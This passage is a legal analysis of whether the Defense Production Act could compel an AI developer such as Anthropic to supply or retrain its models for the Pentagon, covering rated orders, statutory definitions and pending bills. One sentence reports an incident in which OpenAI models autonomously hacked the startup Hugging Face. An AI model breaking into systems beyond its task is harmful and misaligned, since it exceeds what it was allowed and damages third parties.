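Critics across the political spectrum agreed with Amodei that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, a free-market critique, argues that "both characterizations cannot be true". Warren and the Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank, made the same objection.

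The best reply is that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. A hospital may depend on the only maker of a drug and still worry that the maker will stop delivering. The Pentagon had a similar complaint about control. The press report *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires* quotes an official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." On this view, the Pentagon could reasonably have compelled service temporarily while it found a replacement.

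The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, announced on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, gives this reply some support. OpenAI said its deal also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so Lee and colleagues asked whether the Pentagon had objected to the limits themselves or to a vendor's independent control over them. But Warren doubted that OpenAI's terms contained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted.

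The critics also overstated what the Act requires. R Street assumed that the government would have to consider Anthropic's technology indispensable, but Section 101(a) sets a lower standard. The Pentagon can hardly consider everything it buys under rated contracts indispensable.

The reply is much less convincing as a defense of the blacklisting. One of the two laws Hegseth used defines supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had openly refused two uses, which is different from sabotage. If the Pentagon had feared sabotage, it would have had little reason to order the company to keep supplying software for military operations. The contradiction is therefore good evidence about the government's motives, but a court could not use it to decide how far section 101(a) extends.

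### The words that Congress chose

The main problem for the narrow reading is that Congress did not limit the Act to physical goods. The allocation power also covers services and facilities, and Congress defined services to include the development of a "critical technology item". Mehra acknowledges that critical infrastructure can be "cyber-based", but argues that the Act's history and structure confirm a focus on shortages and tangible needs. History is a weak reason to ignore clear statutory language, though it may help a court interpret unclear terms. The Pentagon already uses rated orders for software and IT services.

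A more defensible narrow reading is that the Act covers AI services but limits what the government can demand. The government can use a rated order to obtain a service for a customer, and an allocation order to decide who gets a supply or how they may use it, but a rule about how every company must train its models does neither.

The distinction is harder to draw when the government orders something made for itself, because customers often specify what they want. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions. That makes it harder for the company to argue that a special military model is outside its business, although it had never offered one without the two prohibitions. Rozenshtein thinks the government could describe even forced retraining as the "development" of a critical technology item, but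 doubts that courts would accept the argument.

The narrow reading is strongest against an order that regulates the industry without obtaining or distributing anything, such as a general safety standard for new models. It protects a company much less when the Pentagon is buying a service for its own use, as it was from Anthropic.

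## The case for leaving the decision to Congress

A third view is that Congress should set the limits on military and frontier AI itself, even if a court would uphold an order under section 101(a). On this view, the Act is a poor way to choose those limits because it is a law about production.

### The argument for legislation

Rozenshtein thought the Act's allocation language arguably favored the Pentagon, but he still wanted Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, to set the rules for military AI. He considered the choice of values for military AI "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute." He had argued for congressional rules a week before writing about Hegseth's ultimatum, and he thought the threat strengthened his case. He believed the two sides were fighting because Congress had passed no substantive rules on autonomous weapons or surveillance. With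 such rules, he argued, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it.

The Act's tests concern whether a contract serves the national defense and whether the company can perform it. They don't address when a machine may kill without human approval or which records about Americans the government may feed into a model, which supports leaving those decisions to Congress. An order also binds only the companies that receive it, and the next President can withdraw it, whereas a statute could bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

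Rozenshtein may be too confident that legislation would have prevented the dispute. Legislation could have addressed Amodei's objection to surveillance, which was about gaps in the law, but not the main objection to autonomous weapons, which was that the models are unreliable. Congress might also have authorized the uses that Anthropic refused. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to sell on those terms, but elected legislators would have made the rule in public.

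Congress has already put one limit of this kind into Title I. Under section 104, the government cannot use Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the President or a designee authorizes it. Congress could write a similar clause for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Until it does, section 104 may help the government, because a court could infer that Congress knew how to protect companies from work on particular weapons and chose to do so only for chemical and biological weapons.

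Some legislators also wanted Congress to set rules for the Pentagon after the dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress for vast executive powers, gives their position some legal support. But the doctrine only helps a court decide whether Congress has already granted a power, so it cannot supply the rules these legislators wanted.

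### If an emergency cannot wait

The usual objection is that an emergency may leave Congress no time to act. A model breaking into computer systems could do serious damage within hours. Congress took more than two months to pass even the Act itself in 1950, far too slow for such an incident. It has been slower still on AI. "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body," Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, told a House committee in March 2026, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

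This is a good reason to give the President some emergency power over AI, but Congress could create that power in advance instead of leaving the President to find it in Title I. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill, introduced by members of both parties in July 2026, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models inadvertently and autonomously hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. The bill would grant the shutdown power directly, whereas under Title I the President would have to present a shutdown as a priority or allocation order. But if another such incident happened before Congress passed the bill, the President would have to rely on existing law.

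The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not an emergency of this kind. Hegseth set the deadline himself, and the military could have kept using Claude on the existing terms while Congress debated the disputed uses.

### A law that keeps expiring

The sunset clause, section 717, gives Congress regular opportunities to write rules for AI into the Act. Since 2025, Congress has used them only to change the expiry date.

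Most of the Act expired at the end of September 2025, just as government funding ran out, and Congress did not revive it until November. Congress extended it first to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30. On September 2, Trump signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap law that funds the government through December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, would move the Act's expiry to the same day by replacing the date in section 717(a). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) says the law extends "authorities for a broad range of programs" but does not name the Act, so December 11 is the probable expiry date rather than a confirmed one.

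Congress had not passed another extension by November 30. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that legislators had only a handful of working days left before the shutdown deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The White House had reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress extends the Act through that stopgap, it will have done so four times in about 13 months without settling how the Act applies to AI.

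If the Act lapses, the President can no longer issue new priority or allocation orders, or demand information under section 705. Four sections survive:

- Section 104, the limit on compelled weapons work, which also restricts wage and price controls
- Section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying an order
- Section 708, on voluntary agreements
- Section 721, on government review of foreign investment

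It is less clear what a lapse would do to an order already in force. Under section 717(c), a lapse does not stop the carrying out of contracts and other obligations "entered into" under the Act beforehand. A developer that had accepted a rated contract would therefore still owe the work, but it could argue that it no longer had to put that work ahead of other customers' work. An allocation order would be harder to enforce after a lapse, because it may not involve a contract. The government could call the order an "other obligation", but a company does not "enter into" a command it receives.

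A developer that ignored an order until the Act expired could still be punished, because a general federal law on temporary statutes preserves penalties for violations committed before the expiry date. Section 707 would still protect a developer from liability for complying with the order while the Act was in force. That protection would be less certain if the developer kept obeying an allocation order after the Act lapsed, because a customer could argue that it no longer had to.

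Short extensions also make the Act a weaker threat. A developer that receives an allocation order ten weeks before the Act expires might hope that a court will suspend the order and that Congress will then miss the renewal deadline. That strategy would be risky, since Congress usually renews the Act, but a five-year extension would make it far less attractive.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on March 4 and filed its report on April 15, according to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

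The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the President issue certain orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This new condition is in section 101(b), which covers only orders that control a material's general distribution to civilians. An ordinary rated order does not control that distribution, so the government could still issue one without any declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill concludes that the condition would limit any use of Title I, but Congress would have to attach it to section 101(a) to get that result.

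| Provision | Current law | H.R. 7688 | Effect on the threat to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for orders, section 101(a) | "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense | "necessary" | Slightly harder to justify |
| Control of civilian distribution, section 101(b) | Findings of scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus one of the three emergencies; a one-year limit, which the President may extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress | Probably none, because the Pentagon wanted Claude for its own use |
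| Title I regulations | Departments write and update them | Departments may also waive or revise them to speed up purchases of critical technologies | Possibly easier to carry out |
| Maximum fine, section 103 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Still trivial for a large developer |

The change to section 101(a) would have helped Anthropic most. The Pentagon could no longer have defended an order as merely appropriate, so Anthropic could have argued that an order was unnecessary by pointing to other suppliers, as Senator Wicker did, or to its own offer to continue on the existing terms. But the President would still have been the one who "deems" an order necessary, and the Pentagon had no immediate substitute for Claude. A court reluctant to second-guess the President under the current wording might be almost as reluctant under the new wording.

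The waiver could have helped the Pentagon, if the bill's definition of critical technologies covers AI models. Commerce's regulations currently let suppliers reject some rated orders, for example when the buyer will not accept their regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Under H.R. 7688, the department could waive such a rule to get a critical technology faster. The waiver might therefore have removed one of Anthropic's defenses, even though the bill seems to restrain Title I.

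Even on the Congressional Research Service's reading, the bill would have been a modest obstacle. Hegseth's threat had nothing to do with a natural disaster or public health, so Trump would have needed a national emergency that the order could plausibly address. His 2025 energy emergency would have been a poor fit. But the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and Trump could have declared a new one over military AI the same day. He would have had to justify the declaration publicly, and Congress could have voted to end it, though probably only with enough votes to override a veto.

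The bill would have more effect on an order that controlled who in the country could buy AI chips. Such an order would require one of the three emergencies as well as the existing findings. The controls would end after a year unless the President extended them. A President who wanted to keep restraining AI development through the chip supply would need new authority from Congress after about 18 months at most.

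### Attempts to add AI rules

The committee's members disagreed about AI despite their unanimous vote. At the same meeting, Democrat Sam Liccardo of California offered an amendment in response to the Anthropic dispute. His office had described it in Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) as a ban on federal agencies retaliating against AI and emerging technology vendors. Nextgov reported that it would have forbidden agencies to blacklist companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm US citizens. The committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, with only Democrats in favor.

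Davidson called the amendment "out of place" in a law with a tradition of bipartisan support. French Hill, the committee's Republican chairman, said the Act "should be trying to manage scarcity" and worried about "undercutting all government authority". Hill's first remark fits the narrow reading surprisingly well, since the Pentagon wanted Claude on different terms and had no shortage of it. But a court would give the remark little weight, because one legislator's comment in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1950. Both Republicans said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

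As described, Liccardo's amendment would have protected Anthropic from the blacklisting in Hegseth's ultimatum, but it would not clearly have stopped the Pentagon from carrying out the other threat, ordering the company to supply Claude without restrictions. With blacklisting ruled out, the Pentagon might even have been more tempted to issue such an order. A law meant to protect a developer's limits on the use of its models would have to cover Title I orders as well.

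Another bill, H.R. 8053, went to the same committee on March 24. ModernAction's *DPA Emerging Technology Act of 2026* lists no later action on it.

The annual defense authorization bill is a more promising route, because Congress passes one every year and has often used it to limit the executive branch. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 version banned certain foreign AI products, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Congress is also inclined to impose limits now. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes both the House and Senate bills for 2027 as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

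In June, Davidson tried to add H.R. 7688 to the House version, H.R. 8800. His proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), repeats H.R. 7688's changes to Title I word for word, including the emergency condition in section 101(b). It adds no limit on orders to AI developers. The proposal had not become law by September, when the Act was again due to expire and Congress turned to the ten-week stopgap.

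Senators tried to use the defense bill for a different AI measure, a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had earlier secured the exemption in the bill. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies some antitrust protection.

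## Whether chips, data centers, models and training fall under the Act

The broad and narrow readings differ first on what the Act covers. Baker concluded that it applies to AI as a whole, while Mehra argued that Congress was concerned with shortages and tangible needs. A President's order would concern something specific, such as a shipment of chips or a file of weights, rather than AI in general, and the Act's definitions fit some of these things much better than others.

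### What the definitions cover

Six of the definitions that the U.S. Code collects in 50 U.S.C. 4552 matter for AI:

- Materials include raw materials, commodities, components, "products, and items of supply". They also include technical information or services "ancillary to the use of" those things.
- Services include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" developing, producing, delivering or using an industrial resource or a critical technology item. Effort needed for "other national defense programs and activities" counts too.
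- Facilities include "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", except farms, places of worship and private homes. Services relating to the use of a building also count.
- Industrial resources are materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment that a modern national defense industrial base needs.
- Critical technology items are "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology". The President can make any technology critical by designating it as essential to the national defense.
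- Critical infrastructure means vital systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based.

Materials, services and facilities matter most for compulsion, because they are the only things section 101(a) lets the President allocate. The priority power applies more broadly to "contracts or orders", so the government could give a contract priority without first deciding whether its subject is a material or a service. The government can buy industrial resources and critical technology items under Title III, and both terms also help define services. Critical infrastructure is relevant only to the reason for an order, not to what the President can allocate.

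Congress defined materials, services and facilities by listing what they "include," so a court could extend each term to similar things not on the list. It used "means" to define industrial resources, critical technology items and critical infrastructure, which leaves courts less room to extend those terms.

Until 1991 the President could allocate only "materials and facilities", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Congress added services that year, rewrote the definitions in 1992, and in 2009 extended the definition of services to national defense programs generally. The government was already buying software and computing by then, so the 1950 Congress's focus on steel and aluminum, which critics rely on, is a poor guide to what "services" means.

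No court has applied these definitions to AI. The ratings below therefore rest on the text alone.

| Object | Best-fitting word | Main objection | Strength of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Materials, as components or products | None to the word itself, though many of the factories are abroad | Very strong |
| Data-center capacity | Facilities, including services relating to a building's use | A developer that rents capacity does not control the building | Strong |
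| Paid access to a model | Services | The model answers automatically, which is an odd kind of "effort" | Strong for a defense program, moderate for other customers |
| Model weights | Materials, as a product | The listed examples are mostly physical goods, and the leading American developers do not sell the file | Uncertain |
| The work of training | Services, as development | A company that trains a model for itself is not serving anyone else | Moderate if the government commissions the model, weak otherwise |

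### Chips, data centers and the Vanderbilt argument

The Act covers chips because they are both components and products, so a dispute over allocating them would be about the President's reasons or the effect on civilian buyers. Data centers are almost as easy to classify, since the building is a facility and renting out the computers inside it is a service relating to the building's use. If a cloud company argued that the computers were equipment rather than part of the building, the government could call them materials instead.

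In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for Vanderbilt University, Dodge (2024) makes the fullest argument that the Act covers hardware. Dodge wanted the government to run its own cloud service because a few companies dominate the market. If Congress would not fund one in the usual way, the President could buy the chips with Title III money and use Title I to move the government ahead of other buyers. Dodge argued that GPUs, the chips most AI runs on, likely qualify as industrial resources or critical technology items because military AI depends on them. The Reagan administration set a precedent of sorts in the 1980s, when it used the Act to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics.

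Dodge also relied on the 2003 amendments, in which Congress made protecting critical infrastructure part of national defense and included "cyber-based" systems in the definition of critical infrastructure. The Senate Banking Committee had based those amendments partly on the work of a presidential commission, whose 1997 report counted computing equipment, software and processes for handling data as infrastructure. A 2013 presidential directive then named information technology as one of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Dodge concluded that cloud computing and GPUs fall "comfortably within the scope" of the recommendation Congress had followed.

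This is a persuasive argument for a public cloud, since the government would be buying ordinary hardware for a plausible defense purpose. The plan's weak point is where the chips come from. The Congressional Research Service notes that Title III incentives can go only to "domestic sources". To qualify, a company must generally do substantially all the research and manufacturing its contract requires in the United States or Canada, and buy substantially all its components from companies that do the same. An American chip designer that relies on factories in Taiwan might fail that test.

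The argument is also weaker for an order to an AI developer than for a purchase of chips. The 2003 amendments gave the President another reason to act, but they did not make software a material. The Senate committee could also agree with the commission's conclusion without adopting its definition of infrastructure. The 2013 directive does not make every product in the sector critical either, because the statutory test is whether losing a system or asset would be debilitating. Losing a large cloud provider might well meet that test, but losing one AI model might not if its users could switch to a competitor. The Pentagon could still have made a serious case that Claude was critical while the military had no immediate substitute.

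Past practice suggests that a President would not apply the test strictly. Dodge notes that the Biden administration justified using Title I for infant formula in 2022 by finding that shortages undermined critical infrastructure, and he proposes a similar finding for GPUs. An administration could make the same argument about a widely used AI model, though it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

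### Paid access and the work of training

When a government employee sends a question to Claude, the government is buying a service in the ordinary sense. A developer could object that Congress defined services as "effort" and that the model produces its answers automatically. But the military can use the model only if people keep the servers running, fix faults and install updates. Rozenshtein considered the government's power to have Anthropic fill its orders first well established.

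The Act applies less clearly when the customers are civilian. Suppose the President wanted to shift access to a model from ordinary consumers to power companies during a wave of cyberattacks. The government could argue that the power companies needed the model for a national defense program, the protection of critical infrastructure. That argument is plausible for companies defending the grid, but much less so for an order that simply favored one group of businesses over another.

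Services include effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, which has to be a material. Training therefore qualifies on this basis only if the finished weights are materials. If they are not, the government would have to call the model an industrial resource or connect the training to a defense program. The connection to a defense program is strong if the Pentagon has ordered a model for its own use, but meeting the definition would not settle whether the government could make a company retrain an existing model.

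The argument that training is a service under the Act is weak when a developer has started the training run for its own commercial reasons. A company designing its next product is doing work, but it is not providing a customer with a service that the President could redirect to someone else. The government might have more success with the chips and buildings that the run depends on, since the Act covers those whether or not it covers training.

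### Are model weights materials?

Model weights are the hardest case and probably the most important. Congress did not mention software, data or models in its definition of materials, so the government would have to argue that the weights are either a product or technical information ancillary to one.

The simpler argument is that model weights are a product. A developer spends large sums to make them, and anyone with enough chips can copy and use them. Some developers already distribute their weights to the public, much as software companies distribute programs. The definition does not require a product to be tangible or its maker to offer it for sale, and the word "include" leaves room for things Congress did not foresee.

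A developer would reply that "products" appears in a list with minerals, metals, commodities and components, most of which are physical goods. Courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. The developer could also contrast the Act with the export control rules, under which, as LawAI explains, "items" can include software and data as well as tangible goods. When Congress wanted to cover digital systems in 2003, it added "cyber-based" to the definition of critical infrastructure but did not change the definition of materials. These contrasts help the developer only a little. The Commerce Department administers the export rules under separate authority, and Congress had no particular reason in 2003 to revise a definition of materials it had written eleven years earlier.

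The alternative is to treat the weights as technical information. For comparison, DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, quotes an export rule that defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in forms such as "models, formulae, tables". A weights file is, in effect, a very large set of tables of numbers. The word "models" probably refers to engineering models, not AI models, because it follows blueprints, plans and diagrams in the rule's list.

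The word "ancillary" poses a difficulty for this argument. A repair manual is ancillary to a tank because the buyer wants the tank and needs the manual to maintain it. Calling a frontier model's weights ancillary to chips would reverse that relationship, because developers buy the chips to run the model. Calling the weights ancillary to the model also makes little sense, because they make up most of it.

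The government would have a better case if the model were part of a weapon. Weights that help a drone navigate could be technical information ancillary to the drone. They could also be a "critical component", a term that covers systems and subsystems essential to operating a weapon. Congress expressly included critical components in the Act's definition of "materials". It would be hard to justify applying "critical component" to a general-purpose model that analysts consult through a cloud service, even if they use it to choose targets.

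The weights may also be neither a product nor ancillary information. A developer that sells only access uses its weights to make what it sells, roughly as a chemical company uses a secret process. The Act's definition of industrial resources lists "processes" separately from materials, which suggests that Congress did not consider a process to be a material. The President can allocate only materials, services and facilities, so weights that count as a process may fall outside that power. This is probably the developer's best argument from the text.

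The government could answer that if model weights are an industrial resource, sending a copy to the Pentagon is a service, which the President can allocate. The Act defines services to include effort needed for the "distribution, delivery, or use" of an industrial resource. This argument follows the words of the statute, but it is too broad. Handing over almost anything takes some effort, so the President could allocate any industrial resource by calling its delivery a service, and the limit in section 101(a) to "materials, services, and facilities" would mean very little.

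On balance, "product" is the term that best fits model weights. It is most convincing for published weights, but the government can download those without an order. If a developer has never supplied the weights to anyone, a court could reasonably decide either way.

Even if model weights count as materials, the government's power over them would be limited. The Act's restriction on controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market could apply to them. The power to allocate a material also does not obviously include the power to take a copy of it, since the Act's requisition power has lapsed. The government could try to avoid the definition of materials by placing a rated order for a copy, but it would then have to show that a company can be made to accept a contract for something it does not sell.

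### What the 2023 reporting order proves

Supporters of a broad reading can cite Biden's 2023 reporting order, which already applied the Act to AI. According to LawAI, the order required companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who owned and possessed the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not name the section of the Act it relied on, but its language and later statements from Commerce point to section 705, the Act's information-gathering power.

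Section 705 exists to help the government enforce and administer the Act. By using it on AI developers, the Biden administration took the position that their work fell within the Act's subject matter. Rozenshtein thought this made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. The position also predates the Biden administration. Commerce has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense, and LawAI found that it surveyed the American AI sector as early as 1994.

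The allocation power covers only materials, services and facilities, but the government can use its information power under section 705 without showing that each question concerns one of these. Commerce could ask a company how many engineers it employs, for example, even though Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power. It could also ask who holds a model's weights, even if it had no power to allocate them.

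The order is also a weak precedent for the claim it does support. It recorded one administration's view of the Act and has since been rescinded. LawAI knew of no lawsuit against it in 2024, so that companies reported under it does not show that a court would have agreed with that view. As Rozenshtein put it, showing that AI falls within the statute "doesn't mean every demand is lawful", and each demand under Title I needs its own analysis.

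Congress could settle the matter in H.R. 7688, but the version the House published in April leaves the definitions of materials, services and facilities unchanged. The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the federal committee that coordinates use of the Act. The Congressional Research Service lists artificial intelligence and semiconductors among the fields the subcommittee would consider. The subcommittee would study how such technologies affect national defense, but it could not decide whether a model's weights are materials.

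## Whether a developer can be made to serve the government on new terms

Even if the Act covers an AI service, the government must still show that it can demand the service in the form it wants. The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic might have meant requiring the company to supply Claude without usage limits or to retrain the model. The government's usual tool, a priority order, is designed to get an existing product delivered sooner. It is less suited to changing a supplier's terms, and least suited to obtaining a product that nobody has made yet.

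### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs DPAS, and the department lets the Pentagon and a few other agencies place rated orders themselves. Each order must support an approved program, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* defines as one with the required determination from the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security.

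Under the Code of Federal Regulations, as it stood in May 2025, a rated order needs four elements:

- A rating, which combines DO or DX with a program symbol. For example, an order rated DO-A7 supports defense electronic and communications equipment.
- A delivery date. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count.
- The signature of a person authorized to sign rated orders, or that person's name on an electronic order.
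- A statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow DPAS.

An order missing any of these is an ordinary order. A company that gives it priority anyway has no protection against claims from its other customers, according to the Department of Commerce's supplier guide, *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025).

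DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Commerce can also issue a directive, which can take precedence over a DX order.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. For an emergency preparedness order, the government can shorten the deadline to 12 hours when a hazard is imminent and to six hours once it has occurred, which would give a company very little time to work out whether it had grounds to refuse.

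Without such grounds, the company must accept the order. It cannot charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. It must delay other customers' work, but only if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date.

If the company needs goods or services from American suppliers to fill the order, it must also place rated orders with them, usually with the same rating. Those suppliers must do the same with their own suppliers. The company can leave the rating off small purchases that will arrive on time without it.

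The contents page of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* records further changes to these rules in July 2026, so a developer that received an order would need to check the current text.

### An order to a fictional developer

Suppose a developer called Northgate serves its customers from 100,000 chips in American data centers. Ordinary customers use 60,000 of them. Another 30,000 serve the Energy Department under a DO order that Northgate has already accepted, and 10,000 are idle. The Pentagon now orders access to Northgate's existing model for six months, starting July 1.

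| The Pentagon's order | What Northgate must do |
|---|---|
| DO, enough access to occupy 40,000 chips | Accept. It uses the 10,000 idle chips and takes 30,000 from ordinary customers. |
| DO, enough access to occupy 80,000 chips | Reject the July 1 date, because only 70,000 chips are free of the Energy Department's order. It must offer the earliest date it can meet. |
| DX, enough access to occupy 80,000 chips | Accept. It uses the same 70,000 chips and takes 10,000 from the Energy Department, which it must notify of the delay. |

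Northgate cannot reject the first order on the grounds that it has already sold the capacity to other customers. The Pentagon cannot use a rating to get more access than it needs, or to get it sooner than necessary.

Companies often sell model access as an open-ended service, with the customer asking for more capacity as its needs change. If the Pentagon's contract with Northgate has no fixed delivery dates, each later request for capacity must state a delivery date, and the request counts as rated from the day Northgate receives it, not from the day the parties signed the contract.

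The Pentagon also wants 5,000 chips in a separate, secure data center. Northgate has no such site, so it rents one from Halyard, a fictional cloud company. Northgate must send Halyard a rated order containing all four elements, and Halyard must then give that order priority over its unrated orders, some of which may come from Northgate's competitors.

If Halyard has to buy new chips for the site, the rating might not automatically cover them. Companies need specific authority to use ratings for production equipment or plant expansion, and chips that stay in Halyard's building after the contract ends look more like equipment than part of a delivered product. Halyard could ask the Pentagon or Commerce for that authority. But DPAS has no force outside the United States, so a rating could put Halyard first in line at an American chip company without moving it up the line at a factory in Taiwan.

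### When a developer may refuse

Section 700.13(c) lets a supplier reject a rated order on five grounds, provided that it does not discriminate among customers. Three of them matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

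The last ground could protect models that a developer uses internally but has not released. If the developer had sold a few outside partners access to them, however, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it had sold in the past two years.

All of these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the developer's protection depends on a department that answers to the same President as the Pentagon. A company can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception and can appeal, but Commerce handles both the requests and the appeals.

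The table grades four demands from easiest to hardest, judging by the text and by past practice.

| Demand | Government's best argument | Developer's best answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for an existing service | Suppliers must accept rated orders | It cannot meet the date | Easy |
| Priority on chips and capacity | Ratings pass down the supply chain | New equipment needs specific authority, and foreign factories are out of reach | Easy for existing American capacity, harder for new chips |
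| The same model without usage limits | The President can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate | The limits are regular terms of sale | Uncertain |
| A model retrained without its safeguards | The Act's definition of services includes development | The developer does not perform this service, and Congress never clearly required it to | Difficult |

### First place for models and chips

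The Pentagon may not need a new contract for the first demand. It can add a priority rating to an existing contract, and the supplier must then give that contract priority from the day it receives the change. The Pentagon could probably have done this with its 2025 agreement with Anthropic. That would have moved the military ahead of Anthropic's other customers but left both prohibitions in the contract.

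The government can also use ratings to increase the supply of computing. In March 2025, *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a public comment from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, urged the Trump administration to use Title I to speed up production of critical data-center components. Rated orders for components would help developers that were waiting for equipment, whereas a rated order for existing computing capacity would take some of that capacity away from developers, even if that slowed a training run.

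The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, took a different approach to emergencies. To prepare the military for a major conflict, it recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure that would guarantee the military first claim on computing power in a national emergency. The Pentagon would have to negotiate for this priority access, although Defense One (2025) reported that the plan "grants" it.

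The Pentagon can already issue rated orders, but it still has good reasons to want agreements in advance. An agreement can settle prices, security requirements and how much capacity the provider will release within hours, which the parties would not want to negotiate during a war. A provider that had agreed to such terms would also find it hard to claim later that those terms were not its usual ones. The agreement could also remain binding if the Act lapsed, as long as its legal force did not depend on the Act.

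It is unclear whether the Pentagon has made any agreement of this kind. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on networks that handle classified data, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Some of these companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are the large cloud providers that an emergency agreement would need to include. But permission to use a company's AI on a classified network does not by itself give the Pentagon first claim on that company's chips in a crisis.

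A separate federal project is closer to the plan's idea, though it is not specifically for the military. NITRD, the government's program for coordinating computing research, describes a pilot office for a National Strategic Computing Reserve modeled on the national stockpile of medical supplies. The reserve would arrange resources and access rules in advance so that public agencies could quickly get computing power and expert help in a crisis. It would rely on partnerships with companies and universities rather than compulsory orders.

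### The same model without usage limits

Anthropic's two prohibitions were in its contract, so the company could have dropped them without engineering work. The legal question is whether the government can choose the terms on which it buys.

The developer could refuse a priority order from the Pentagon on the ground that the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms of sale. The government might reply that terms of sale cover things like price and delivery, not what the buyer does with the product. It might also argue that usage limits are not "regularly established" if the developer negotiates them with each customer. This second argument would have been weak against Anthropic, which had relaxed other restrictions for the military but had always kept the two in dispute. It would be stronger against a developer that had waived the same limit for another customer, because a supplier cannot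 refuse orders on this ground selectively.

Commerce could then direct the developer to accept. But a department cannot expand its own powers by setting aside one of its rules, so the government would still have to show that section 101(a) lets the President dictate the terms of a sale.

The government would argue that the power to require "acceptance" of a contract must extend to the terms, because a contract consists of them. But the same reasoning would cover the price, so the government could order a developer to accept a contract selling it a year of model access for a dollar. Baker finds nothing in the Act that requires companies to accept less than fair market value, though he wants Congress to make the pricing rules clearer. If the acceptance power does not extend to every term, the government has to explain why it extends to usage limits.

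An allocation order avoids some of this difficulty because, as Rozenshtein noted, the phrase "upon such conditions" arguably lets the President set the terms. Baker called this the kind of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". His remark explains why the government would want to rely on the phrase and why a court might hesitate to read too much into it.

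A developer could argue that conditions normally restrict what a recipient may do with the goods. For example, the government might allocate aluminum to a factory on the condition that the factory use it for aircraft. The Pentagon, as the recipient, would have been using a condition to free itself from the supplier's restrictions. This argument rests on ordinary practice rather than the statute's text, which doesn't limit conditions to recipients.

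The government has recently turned to the allocation power again after decades of rarely using it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) describes an order that, since August 27, 2026, has required American companies to allocate all their monthly sales of certain battery scrap and tungsten waste to American buyers. The order is due to last a year, and exporters need a separate authorization from Commerce. Commerce put the underlying rule into effect the day it was published.

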